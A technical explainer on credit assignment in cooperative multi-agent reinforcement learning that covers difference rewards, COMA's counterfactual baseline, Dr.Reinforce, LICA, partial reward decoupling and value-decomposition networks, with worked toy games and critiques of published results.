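Any fixed default preserves the ranking of actions in a one-step task, but some defaults leave more noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer's "aristocrat utility" avoids the choice by subtracting an average over the actions the agent might have taken:

$$A_i(\mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, R(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, b)$$

The name refers loosely to comparing the agent's action with the average one. COMA, developed by Foerster and colleagues, makes this comparison using a critic's predictions instead of rewards.

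The effect on noise is easy to calculate for the three games when both agents work half the time. In the table, the signal that agent 1 receives has its sign reversed if the agent idled, so a positive update always makes working more likely.

| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average update with any of the signals | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Variance, team reward | 29 | 18.75 | 68.75 |
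| Variance, difference reward with idle as default | 9 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Variance, aristocrat utility | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

On average, all three signals push agent 1 equally strongly towards working. The aristocrat utility has the least noise in every game, and in the additive game all its updates are correct.

The weakness of the aristocrat utility is that its average depends on the agent's current policy. As the agent learns from this utility, its policy changes, and the probabilities used to compute the payoff become outdated. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem. They suggest instead using a fixed default close to the agent's average action, even if no agent could take that default as an action.

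They tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which each of many players chooses which night of the week to visit a bar. A night is enjoyable only if neither too few nor too many come. The three defaults were staying at home, attending all seven nights, and attending a seventh of each night. When each player chose one night, the fractional default quickly led to the best possible attendance. Staying at home did quite well, while attending every night did poorly. The plain team reward worked adequately for small groups but did steadily worse as groups grew.

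Staying at home is easier to use as the default, however, because a player can compute its difference reward from the attendance on its own night alone. The fractional default requires the attendance on all seven nights.

### A crowded beach

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014), using 100 agents on a beach with five sections. Half the agents start at a hotel on one section and half at a hotel on another. Each agent stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring section. A section with $x$ agents is worth $x e^{-x/7}$, which is highest when $x$ is seven. The team reward is the sum over the five sections.

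With 20 agents on each section, the team reward is 5.74. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a reward of 10.30. The fifth section earns almost nothing, but the other four each earn the maximum possible.

The table gives the value of a section for different numbers of agents, along with the difference reward of each agent there.

| Agents on the section | Value of the section | Difference reward |
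|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.575 | +0.029 |
| 8 | 2.551 | −0.024 |
| 20 | 1.149 | −0.110 |
| 72 | 0.002 | −0.0003 |

Suppose the team has reached the best arrangement and an agent on the crowded section considers moving to a section with seven agents. If its reward is the value of its own section, it gains about 2.55 by moving, although the team loses 0.024. With the difference reward, it would receive −0.024 for moving and −0.0003 for staying, so it stays.

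Devlin and colleagues trained agents on each reward for 20,000 episodes and repeated every experiment 30 times. Agents that learned from the value of their own section performed poorly. Those that learned from the team reward did significantly better, and those that learned from the difference reward did significantly better still. In the table, one agent's move typically changes the team reward by a few hundredths, which the random moves of the 99 other agents easily hide. This may be why agents trained on the team reward did worse than those trained on the difference reward.

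The result was different in their other task, in which four agents start near the centre of a grid and look for four points of interest near the corners. Only the best observation of each point counts towards the team reward. Each agent's local reward was the quality of its own observations, even if a teammate had a better view. Agents with the local reward did as well as agents with the difference reward on a 10×10 grid and significantly better on a 100×100 grid.

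Devlin and colleagues attribute the result on the small grid to the lack of conflict between the agents. When agents rarely get in each other's way, a selfish reward does little damage and has very little noise. The difference reward may also be too sparse here, because an agent receives nothing for approaching a point that a teammate observes more closely.

### A failure over several steps

A higher difference reward guarantees a higher team reward within a single step, but this can fail when an agent's action changes what happens later.

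Suppose agent 1 first chooses whether to leave a door open or lock it. Neither choice brings an immediate reward. At the next step, if the door is open, the rest of the team scores 10 without agent 1's help. If the door is locked, the team scores 8 when agent 1 unlocks it and 0 otherwise. The default action is to do nothing, and later rewards are not discounted.

| Agent 1's first action | Team reward at step 2 | Team reward at step 2 with the default | Summed difference rewards |
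|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lock the door, then unlock it | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that maximises its summed difference rewards will lock the door so that it can earn credit for unlocking it later. This lowers the team's total reward by 2.

The sum of agent $i$'s difference rewards over a run is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_{i,t} = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_{-i,t}, c_i)$$

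The last term leaves out the agent's action at step $t$, but the state $s_t$ still depends on the agent's earlier actions. Agent 1 can therefore lower the subtracted term from 10 to 0 by locking the door. Devlin and colleagues note that, on theoretical grounds, there must be tasks like this one in which difference rewards change which joint policies are equilibria.

The choice of default matters more here than in a one-step task. If the default at step 2 were unlocking any locked door, the sum would be 0 for both choices, so the agent would have no preference.

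A better comparison replaces all of the agent's actions from the beginning of the run. If doing nothing at step 1 leaves the door open, the comparison run earns 10. The agent then receives $10 - 10 = 0$ for leaving the door open and $8 - 10 = -2$ for locking it, which ranks the two choices correctly. This requires simulating the whole run separately for each agent. An early version of the wonderful life utility, in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, avoids the problem in theory by fixing everything that the agent's choice affects, including later events, but these effects are hard to identify in a large system.

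### Dr.Reinforce

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, apply difference rewards to tasks with many steps through an algorithm called Dr.Reinforce. It works as follows:

1. The team plays a whole episode with its current policies.
2. For each agent and each step, the algorithm calculates the aristocrat utility. It averages the rewards for all the actions the agent might have taken at that step, weighted by the agent's policy, and subtracts this average from the actual reward.
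3. It adds up these differences from each step to the end of the episode, with the usual discounting, to get the "difference return".
4. Each agent updates its policy with REINFORCE, using the difference return in place of the ordinary return $G_t$.

Castellini and colleagues claim that the difference reward subtracts a baseline without changing the average gradient. If so, Dr.Reinforce would converge to a local optimum of the team's return, as training on the plain team reward does, but with less noise.

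The door example contradicts this claim. Suppose agent 1 unlocks a locked door half the time. The average reward behind a locked door is then 4, so the agent's difference at step 2 is $8 - 4 = 4$ if it unlocks the door and $0 - 4 = -4$ if it doesn't, which average to 0. If the door is open, the difference is always $10 - 10 = 0$. The choice at step 1 therefore receives no signal on average, although leaving the door open would earn the team 6 more.

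The same thing happens in any task where the agents see the full state and choose independently. In every later state, the actual reward and the subtracted average have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero and only the reward at the current step remains. On average, Dr.Reinforce therefore trains each agent to maximise its immediate effect on the reward, whatever the discount factor.

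The proof treats the subtracted terms for later steps as independent of the agent's current action, but they depend on it because the action influences later states. Castellini and colleagues recognise a similar problem when agents see only part of the state. They don't take the same step in that case, because an agent's later history contains its current action, and they conclude that convergence isn't guaranteed. But the full state, like a history, can also depend on earlier actions.

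One of their suggested repairs is to average over a fixed policy instead of the current one, but this brings back the original door problem. If the fixed policy unlocks the door half the time, an agent that locks the door and then unlocks it receives $8 - 4 = 4$, compared with 0 for leaving it open.

### Estimating rewards for actions not taken

Difference rewards require the reward for a joint action the team did not take. A designer can calculate it from a known reward function or measure it in a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but neither is usually available for a team of real robots.

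Dr.ReinforceR, a variant of Dr.Reinforce, learns a model of the reward function instead. A neural network receives the state and the joint action and learns to predict the team reward by minimising the squared error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_t - \hat{R}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right)^2$$

The algorithm then uses the network to make a prediction for each action the agent might have taken. With ten possible actions, this takes ten predictions per agent, however large the team is. The agents don't need the network after training.

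Predicting the immediate reward is easier than training COMA's critic, which has to predict all future rewards. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, and its targets move as the policies change. The reward network has fixed targets, but it must still be accurate for joint actions that the team rarely tries.

Castellini and colleagues tested both versions on a 10×10 grid with teams of three, five and eight agents. In one task, rovers spread out over an equal number of landmarks, and the team reward depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest rover. In the other, predators follow a prey that moves at random, and the team receives a bonus when the prey is within one cell of a predator. They report 30 runs for each method in the main text but 10 in the appendix.

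On the rover task, both versions beat all the other learning methods at every team size, although the gap narrowed in larger teams. Dr.ReinforceR also performed best on the predator task, but plain REINFORCE with the team reward did almost as well, while COMA did extremely poorly. On the rover task, COMA's critic had prediction errors larger than the whole range of true values, while the reward network's errors stayed low.

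These results don't show that Dr.Reinforce can plan ahead. Each step towards a landmark can improve the rovers' reward right away, so maximising the immediate reward works well. The predator results are harder to explain, because a predator several cells away from the prey gains nothing from its next move. The agents share one network, which may have generalised from positions closer to the prey.

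The comparison with COMA is also fragile. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, reported that COMA easily learned good policies with three rovers and that Dr.ReinforceR fell short of the exact version in larger rover teams. COMA's policy learning rate on the rover task, chosen by a search over standard values, was 0.00005 in the earlier paper and 0.01 in the later one, 200 times higher. The networks also differed, so it's hard to tell how much of COMA's failure comes from the method itself.

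The 2022 version adds StarCraft battles, with ten runs on each map. The game couldn't supply rewards for alternative actions, so Dr.ReinforceR could be tested but Dr.Reinforce could not. Dr.ReinforceR was almost never worse than the other methods tested. The exception was the map so_many_baneling, where COMA did well. Castellini and colleagues suggest that Dr.ReinforceR chose the most rewarding action at each step, such as hitting an enemy, and never discovered the strategy that wins the battle. This would be expected of an algorithm that learns only from immediate rewards.

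#### Using only local information

A central reward network needs every agent's actions during training. Castellini and colleagues also tested a method by Colby and colleagues in which each agent learns its own estimate $\hat{R}_i(s, a_i)$ of the team reward, based on its own action alone. The agent then receives

$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) - \hat{R}_i(s, c_i)$$

This needs less communication but loses much of the benefit. In the additive game, if agent 1 works half the time, agent 2 learns that the team earns 3 on average when agent 2 idles. It then receives $10 - 3 = 7$ for working beside a working teammate and $4 - 3 = 1$ for working alone. The true difference reward is 4 in both cases. The estimate doesn't depend on what agent 1 did, so the method only subtracts a constant, and agent 1's influence remains. The method can do better if the state reveals what the teammates are likely to do.

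In the beach problem, by contrast, an agent can compute its difference reward exactly from local information. It affects only its own section, so it needs to know only the number of agents there.

### Potential-based difference rewards

Devlin and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based reward shaping, a way to give agents hints without changing what they should ultimately do. A designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough measure of how promising it is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

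$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives extra reward when it enters a promising state and loses it again when it leaves. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards over a whole run add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Other kinds of extra reward can teach the wrong behavior. Devlin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for staying balanced and learned to ride in circles instead of reaching its destination.

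Their method, "counterfactual as potential" (CaP), keeps the team reward and uses the reward the team would earn without agent $i$ as the potential. This removes the incentive to lock the door. Suppose the starting potential is 0. At step 2, the potential is 10 if the door is open and 0 if locked.

| Agent 1's first action | Shaped reward at step 1 | Shaped reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
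| Leave the door open | $0 + 10 - 0 = 10$ | $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$ | 10 |
| Lock the door, then unlock it | $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$ | $8 + 0 - 0 = 8$ | 8 |

The totals match the team reward, and the agent immediately learns the value of an open door. More generally, CaP preserves the equilibria of the original task, so the agents can still settle on a poor one, such as both idling when each would lose by working alone.

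CaP significantly outperformed the plain team reward on the beach and on both grids. Its stronger guarantee came with lower performance than the difference reward on the beach.

Their other method, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. It performed best in every task, and in the one-step beach task it converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone. But the potential assigned seven agents to each of four sections and 72 to the fifth, which is the best arrangement, so writing it required already knowing the solution the agents were meant to learn.

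The result on the 100×100 grid is more convincing. There, the potential only encouraged agents to move away from the centre, and final performance was 196% better with DRiP than with the difference reward alone. The potential still gave agents useful knowledge, since the points of interest were near the corners. DRiP also has the difference reward's weakness over several steps, because adding the potential does not change the agent's preference for the locked door.

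### Tasks that need several agents at once

These methods do little to help when both agents idle in the both-needed game, because neither gains by working alone. Zerbel and Tumer point out more generally in *The Power of Suggestion* that agents with shaped rewards still have to find good joint actions by chance.

*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer, 2016) addresses this by adding imagined copies of the agent until the team reward is no longer zero, then comparing that reward with the actual one. The agent receives the higher of this value and its ordinary difference reward. In the both-needed game, an agent that works alone would earn the team 10 with one imagined copy, so it receives 10 instead of 0. Its teammate has the same incentive, and both learn to work.

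Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 simulated robots exploring 10 points of interest. A point counted only if three robots observed it, or six in a harder version. They also tested teams of nine robots of different types with 15 points. They report that D++ outperformed both the team reward and the ordinary difference reward, and that it could still find good policies when the task required closer cooperation.

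The method needs a simulator or reward model that can handle agents that don't exist. It also no longer guarantees that a higher payoff means a higher team reward. If each worker in the both-needed game subtracts 2 from the team reward, an agent that works alone lowers that reward from 0 to −2. With an imagined copy of the agent, the team reward would be $10 - 4 = 6$, so the agent receives $6 - (-2) = 8$. This payoff is useful if its teammate soon learns to work as well. If the teammate has broken down, the agent will keep working alone and the team will keep losing 2.

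## Counterfactual baselines and COMA

Computing a difference reward requires the reward for an action the agent did not take, which the video game StarCraft can't supply. Foerster and colleagues therefore developed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which trains a critic to predict the outcome of the alternative action.

COMA repeats four steps:

1. The team plays with its current policies, and each agent chooses actions from its own history.
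2. A central critic learns $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the return that follows each joint action, from these runs.
3. For each agent at each step, the algorithm subtracts a counterfactual baseline from the critic's prediction. The baseline is the average prediction over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by its policy, with the other agents' actions fixed:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, b)$$

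4. Each agent updates its policy with the policy gradient, using $A_i$ in place of $Q$.

This is the aristocrat utility applied to predicted returns.

COMA's critic reduces the computation needed for the baseline by taking the teammates' actions as inputs, along with the state, and having one output for each of agent $i$'s own actions. A single forward pass therefore gives all the action values used in the formula. With five agents that have ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs, while a network with one output for each joint action would need 100,000.

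With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the critic can't list every alternative action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* suggests sampling them, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for tasks with several objectives. It calculates a separate advantage for each objective, so an action can receive positive credit for one and negative credit for another.

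### Why the baseline does not change the goal

COMA's baseline depends on the teammates' actions but not on agent $i$'s own, so it meets the earlier condition for leaving the average gradient unchanged. With the state, the histories and the teammates' actions fixed, it is a constant $b$. Its average contribution to agent $i$'s gradient is, apart from the minus sign,

$$\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_i)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid h_i) = b \sum_{a} \nabla \pi_i(a \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

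The first step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The result is zero for every state and every choice by the teammates, so it is also zero on average.

With an accurate critic, COMA therefore optimizes the same objective as training on the plain team reward and changes only the noise. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum under several conditions, including that the critic learns sufficiently faster than the policies. The same argument applies if the baseline comes from a separate run without the agent, as in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*.

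The proof requires the agents to choose simultaneously. If a teammate sees agent $i$'s action before choosing its own, agent $i$ also affects the reward through the teammate's action, and holding that action fixed leaves out this effect. *COSAC* therefore separates an agent's direct effect from its indirect effect through later agents. It assumes the team reward is a sum of one component per agent and estimates these components by regression instead of training a critic.

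COMA also gives agents no incentive to make themselves needed. In the door example, suppose agent 1 locks the door half the time and unlocks a locked door half the time. Leaving the door open gives a return of 10, and locking it gives an average return of 4. The baseline at step 1 is 7, so the advantage is +3 for leaving the door open and −3 for locking it.

When the door is locked, unlocking it has an advantage of $8 - 4 = 4$. This makes agent 1 more likely to unlock the door at step 2, but unlike summed difference rewards, COMA does not add the 4 to the credit for locking it at step 1. In COMA, the baseline at each step affects only the update for that step's action, and that action cannot influence the baseline.

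### Credit relative to an agent's habits

The table shows the advantages of agents 1 and 2 when both work, assuming an accurate critic.

| How often each agent works | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

In the additive game, for example, the team earns 10 if agent 1 works and 4 if it idles. If agent 1 works half the time, its baseline is 7 and the advantage of working is 3. If it works 90% of the time, the baseline rises to 9.4 and the advantage falls to 0.6, although working still adds 6 to the team reward.

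In general, if agent $i$ works with probability $p_i$ and its difference reward for working is $D_i$, its advantage is $(1-p_i)D_i$ when it works and $-p_iD_i$ when it idles. An agent that almost always works therefore receives almost no credit for working but a large penalty for idling. In the additive game, if agent 1 works with probability 0.9, its penalty for idling is 5.4.

This makes sense as a learning signal, because a reliable agent has little left to learn about working. But COMA's credit compares an action with what that agent usually does, so it is a poor measure of contribution. A manager who used it to set robots' pay would give an unreliable robot five times as much as a reliable one for moving the same boxes.

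### The original StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in 2017 on battles between small teams, with one agent controlling each unit. Each agent could see only as far as its weapon could reach. The shared reward was the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, with bonuses for killing enemies and winning.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" reports 35 independent trials of each method on four maps. Each side had three marines on the first map (3m), five marines on the second (5m), five flying units called wraiths on the third (5w), and two dragoons and three zealots on the fourth (2d_3z). The table gives average win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

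| Map | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83 ± 3% | 83 ± 5% | 87 ± 3% |
| 5m | 67 ± 5% | 71 ± 9% | 81 ± 5% |
| 5w | 65 ± 3% | 76 ± 1% | 82 ± 3% |
| 2d_3z | 36 ± 6% | 39 ± 5% | 47 ± 5% |

Central-V and central-QV are versions of COMA without the counterfactual baseline. Central-V learns only the value $V$ of each state, while central-QV learns both $Q$ and $V$ and gives every agent the same advantage, $Q - V$. Central-QV's policies have the same structure and training as COMA's, so comparing central-QV with COMA isolates the effect of using a separate baseline for each agent.

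COMA won more often on every map. If the trials were independent, the intervals imply a clear difference on 5w and a narrower one on 2d_3z. The difference on 5m falls just short of statistical significance, and the one on 3m could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also can't show that COMA assigned credit accurately. Central-QV takes the difference between the predictions of two separately learned functions, while COMA compares predictions from the same critic, so COMA's errors may partly cancel. This could explain some of its advantage. COMA also didn't master every map. On 2d_3z, a hand-written rule that made units advance and attack one enemy at a time won 63% of battles.

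### Actions the critic has rarely seen

The critic learns only from the actions agents take. Suppose agent 1 works 99% of the time in the additive game and agent 2 always works. The critic quickly learns that WW earns 10, but it has few examples of agent 1 idling. If it predicts 12 for idling instead of the correct 4, idling has an advantage of about +2 instead of −6, even though the critic's predictions are correct in 99% of plays.

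*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) directly checks the credit a critic assigns to agents. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a simulated fire, and each has 20 possible actions. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with a different action but the same random events, such as where sparks land.

The study examined four trained COMA-style critics, whose predictions explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return. For each agent at selected moments, Moghaddasi replayed all 20 actions to the end of the episode and compared the resulting credit with the critic's. The critics' errors were 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from giving every action zero credit. At earlier moments, with more replays to reduce the noise, the ratio was 20 to 42.

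A critic can predict returns well and still assign credit badly, because random events often affect returns much more than one agent's action does. Suppose returns typically vary by 100 from one fire to the next, while an agent's choice changes the return by 1. A critic with a typical prediction error of 10 then explains 99% of the variance, but its error is ten times as large as the effect of the agent's choice.

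These errors in size don't by themselves explain poor learning, because the training algorithm rescales the advantages in each batch. The updates would stay the same if every credit were ten times too large. The ranking of the actions matters more, but the replays were too noisy to check it, even with 256 replays per action for one critic. One warning sign is that the critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as did untrained critics.

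Moghaddasi also trained teams with four signals, using eight runs per signal. The score is how long the map's cells burned, averaged over the middle half of the runs, so lower is better.

| Signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| COMA-style credit | 27.0% |
| Reward for treating cells at or near the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward calculated by replay | 20.9% |

COMA-style credit did no better than the shared reward, but four of its eight policies had stopped learning because their outputs had hit a limit. Removing the limit let most of them continue learning, but the teams still scored 27.3%. When the critic was trained on replayed one-step outcomes of actions the agents had not taken, the teams scored 26.9%.

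The winning signal sums difference rewards over time, so in principle it has the flaw from the door example. An agent could let a fire grow to earn more credit for fighting it later. The low burn score suggests that this was not a serious problem here, or at least that the benefits outweighed it.

*A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) also tries to avoid unfamiliar actions. It replaces COMA's average with a single learned default action, chosen so that the critic has enough data to estimate its value accurately.

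### Fading signals and LICA

Foerster and colleagues found that COMA trained more steadily than central-V. They attribute this steadiness to COMA's gradient, which shrinks towards zero as each agent settles on one action. This is useful when the agents have found a good policy, but it also makes it hard for them to leave a bad one.

In the both-needed game, for example, suppose each agent works only a tenth of the time. An agent's teammate then idles in nine plays out of ten, and in those plays the agent's advantage is zero whatever it does. The average signal is therefore weak, and the agents need to explore more to strengthen it. Removing the baseline wouldn't help, since the proof shows that the average gradient would be the same without it.

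*Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes LICA, a method that encourages exploration and does not calculate separate credit for each agent. Its critic receives each agent's action probabilities, and each agent then adjusts its probabilities to raise the critic's prediction.

In the additive game, if agents 1 and 2 work with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected team reward is $6p_1 + 4p_2$. A critic that learned this formula would have slopes of 6 and 4, the same as the difference rewards. The table gives agent 1's slope in each game.

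| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected team reward | $6p_1 + 4p_2$ | $10p_1p_2$ | $10(p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2)$ |
| Agent 1's slope | 6 | $10p_2$ | $10(1-p_2)$ |

The slopes depend on the teammate's policy but not on agent 1's own. However, the critic may not learn these formulas, because it trains on the actions agents took, represented as probabilities of 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but report that training works well in practice.

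Besides the slope, the update depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in the network's outputs. This response usually weakens as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so LICA's signal can fade too. To counter this, LICA rewards entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. Many methods do so, but LICA strengthens the push towards randomness as the policy becomes more predictable.

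LICA also uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn the state into the weights that the critic applies to the agents' actions. The value of an action can then depend more directly on the state.

Zhou and colleagues tested LICA on six StarCraft II maps, with five runs per map. Its largest gains over earlier methods were on the two hardest maps. In further tests on one map, replacing the hypernetwork with an ordinary critic clearly hurt performance. The new entropy reward mattered less, since a carefully tuned ordinary one reached similar win rates, though small changes in the ordinary reward's strength had unpredictable effects.

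Their theoretical argument against COMA is weaker. In their example, two cars at a junction earn 1 if exactly one of them drives and 0 otherwise. They argue that COMA's advantages average zero, so with an accurate critic the cars would on average do no better than chance. But an agent's advantages average zero over its own policy in any game, because COMA's baseline is the average of the critic's values over that policy.

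COMA's update depends on whether driving has a higher average advantage than waiting. The two are equal when the other car drives exactly half the time, and any method that follows the true gradient would also receive no signal there. If the other car drives 60% of the time, waiting is better, and COMA favours it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that LICA learns faster on this game, but it doesn't support the claim that an accurate COMA can't learn the game.

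### Noise in larger teams

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much noise teammates add to an agent's updates by comparing two estimates of the gradient. One uses the value of the full joint action, and the other uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over its teammates' possible actions. Both assume perfectly accurate critics.

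Without a baseline, the extra variance of the first estimate is at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage that any agent's action can have with the others' actions fixed, and $B$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. This limit grows in proportion to the number of teammates. With COMA's baseline, the factor $n-1$ disappears and only the agent's own largest advantage counts:

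$$\frac{(\epsilon_i B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

COMA therefore removes the direct effect of team size on the limit. It doesn't remove all the noise, because $\epsilon_i$ can still be large, as in Kuba and colleagues' example of an agent that can undo all its teammates' mistakes with one action. The result also doesn't account for the critic's own errors, which were the main concern in the wildfire study.

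*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles noise from teammates differently. It uses a COMA-like baseline, but its predictor learns the teammates' typical behaviour instead of receiving their actual actions. If COMA's critic did the same in the one-suffices game, with both agents working half the time, it would predict 10 for working and 5 for idling. An agent would then receive a credit of 2.5 for working even when its teammate had already done the job.

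#### A better baseline

COMA's baseline also isn't the one that minimises noise. Kuba and colleagues show that the best baseline is a different weighted average of the predictions:

$$b^*(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \frac{\sum_a \pi_i(a)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a) \rVert^2\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, a)}{\sum_a \pi_i(a)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a) \rVert^2}$$

This gives more weight than COMA does to actions that cause large updates, which are usually the rare ones.

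To see the difference in the additive game, suppose agent 2 works and agent 1 works 90% of the time. If a standard logistic function sets agent 1's probability of working, the update is 0.1 times the signal when it works and −0.9 times the signal when it idles. Positive updates in the table make working more likely.

| Baseline | Value | Update after working | Update after idling | Average update | Variance |
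|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | −3.60 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| COMA | 9.4 | 0.06 | 4.86 | 0.54 | 2.07 |
| Best | 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

All three average 0.54, as the proof requires. COMA always pushes agent 1 in the right direction, but it makes tiny updates most of the time and a very large one when the agent idles, so its variance is slightly higher than with no baseline. The best baseline gives the same update every time. COMA's baseline equals the best one when an agent works half the time, which is why the aristocrat utility had no noise in that case in the additive game.

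With more than two actions, even the best baseline usually leaves some noise in the gradient estimate. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, an agent usually chooses an action worth 2 and rarely chooses one worth 100. The variance of the estimate is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the best baseline.

For large neural networks, they calculate the weights using only the network's final outputs, which takes much less computation. This improved COMA on three easy StarCraft maps. They report no COMA results on harder maps because it does badly there. It also raised multi-agent PPO's win rate from zero to 90% on one hard map. But they had switched off PPO's usual way of estimating advantages to make the comparison fair, so the gain over a standard version might be smaller.

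### Ignoring rewards an agent cannot affect

Sometimes each agent has its own reward and the team tries to maximise the sum. These separate rewards provide more information than a single team reward. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) uses this information to leave irrelevant rewards out of each agent's updates.

In one example, three robots in a car factory each have their own reward. One supplies wheels, another supplies car bodies, and the third assembles them. The wheel and body robots don't affect each other's work, so the wheel robot can ignore the body robot's reward. It must still count the assembly robot's reward, because assembly depends on the wheels. Counting the rewards an agent affects gives it a reason to help teammates, which a purely selfish reward would not.

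Agent $i$'s relevant set consists of the agents whose future rewards depend on $i$'s action. Leaving out the other agents' rewards doesn't change the average gradient, because the expected value of those rewards doesn't depend on $i$'s action and therefore works like a baseline. The set can change from step to step. For example, two cars may need to consider each other only as they approach the same junction.

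Freed and colleagues estimate the sets with an attention mechanism, the part of the critic that weights each agent's information. If agent $i$ has very little weight in the prediction of agent $j$'s reward, the algorithm drops agent $j$'s reward from agent $i$'s update. Mistakenly dropping a reward that matters could bias agent $i$'s learning.

They argue that COMA can remove such terms only when an agent affects nobody's reward, but with an accurate critic, COMA also removes them when the agent affects some rewards. The team's value is the sum of the individual values, and any part that agent $i$ can't affect cancels because it appears in both the prediction and the baseline. Partial reward decoupling helps because real critics make errors and returns are noisy.

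In one test, 30 agents worked in pairs, and each was rewarded only for its partner's progress towards a goal. Late in training, partial reward decoupling reduced gradient variance more than tenfold compared with using every agent's rewards. COMA learned faster on this task but was unstable. In the other tests, which involved collisions and competing goals, partial reward decoupling generally performed best.

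With eight agents on the paired task, COMA also did worse than a version that used the same total reward but replaced COMA's advantage with generalised advantage estimation, which relies more on observed rewards and less on the critic's predictions. Freed and colleagues suspect that errors in COMA's critic caused the gap, which fits the later wildfire results.

The method does not help when all agents share a single reward, because any agent that affects that reward must then consider the whole team.

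## Splitting the team's value among agents

COMA learns one value for the whole team and then works out each agent's credit from it. Value decomposition instead gives each agent its own value and uses a formula to combine these values into a prediction of the team's return. The algorithm compares only this combined prediction with the team reward, and adjusts the separate values until the prediction fits.

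In value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, the formula is a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Training applies ordinary Q-learning to this sum. The target is the team reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, and no agent receives a reward of its own. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the current sum from the target and uses the error to adjust every agent's value.

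Suppose that in the additive game, agent 1's values have reached 6 for working and 0 for idling, and agent 2's value for idling is 0. Agent 1 now works while agent 2 idles, and the team earns 6. If agent 2 were an independent learner, it would raise its value for idling towards 6. With VDN, the sum of the two agents' values, 6 + 0, already equals the reward, so the error is zero and agent 2's value for idling stays at 0.

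After training, each agent chooses the action with its own highest value. A sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so these separate choices also maximise the predicted team value.

### Tests in small mazes

Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents that could see only four squares ahead and two to each side. There were three games:

- In Switch, the agents start at different ends of a map and must reach goals at the opposite ends. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. The team scores a point whenever an agent reaches its goal.
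- In Fetch, the agents carry objects from one side of the map to the other. The team scores 3 for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The best plan is to alternate, so that one agent picks up an object while the other returns to base.
- In Checkers, an apple is worth 10 points if the first agent eats it and 1 point if the second does, while a lemon costs 10 points or 1 point. The second agent should therefore clear the lemons out of the way and leave the apples to its teammate.

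The seven tasks were Checkers and three versions each of Switch and Fetch, with an open map, one corridor or two corridors. Each method had ten runs of 50,000 episodes on each task. On average across the tasks, every method that used value decomposition did better than both independent learners and a central controller that chose joint actions.

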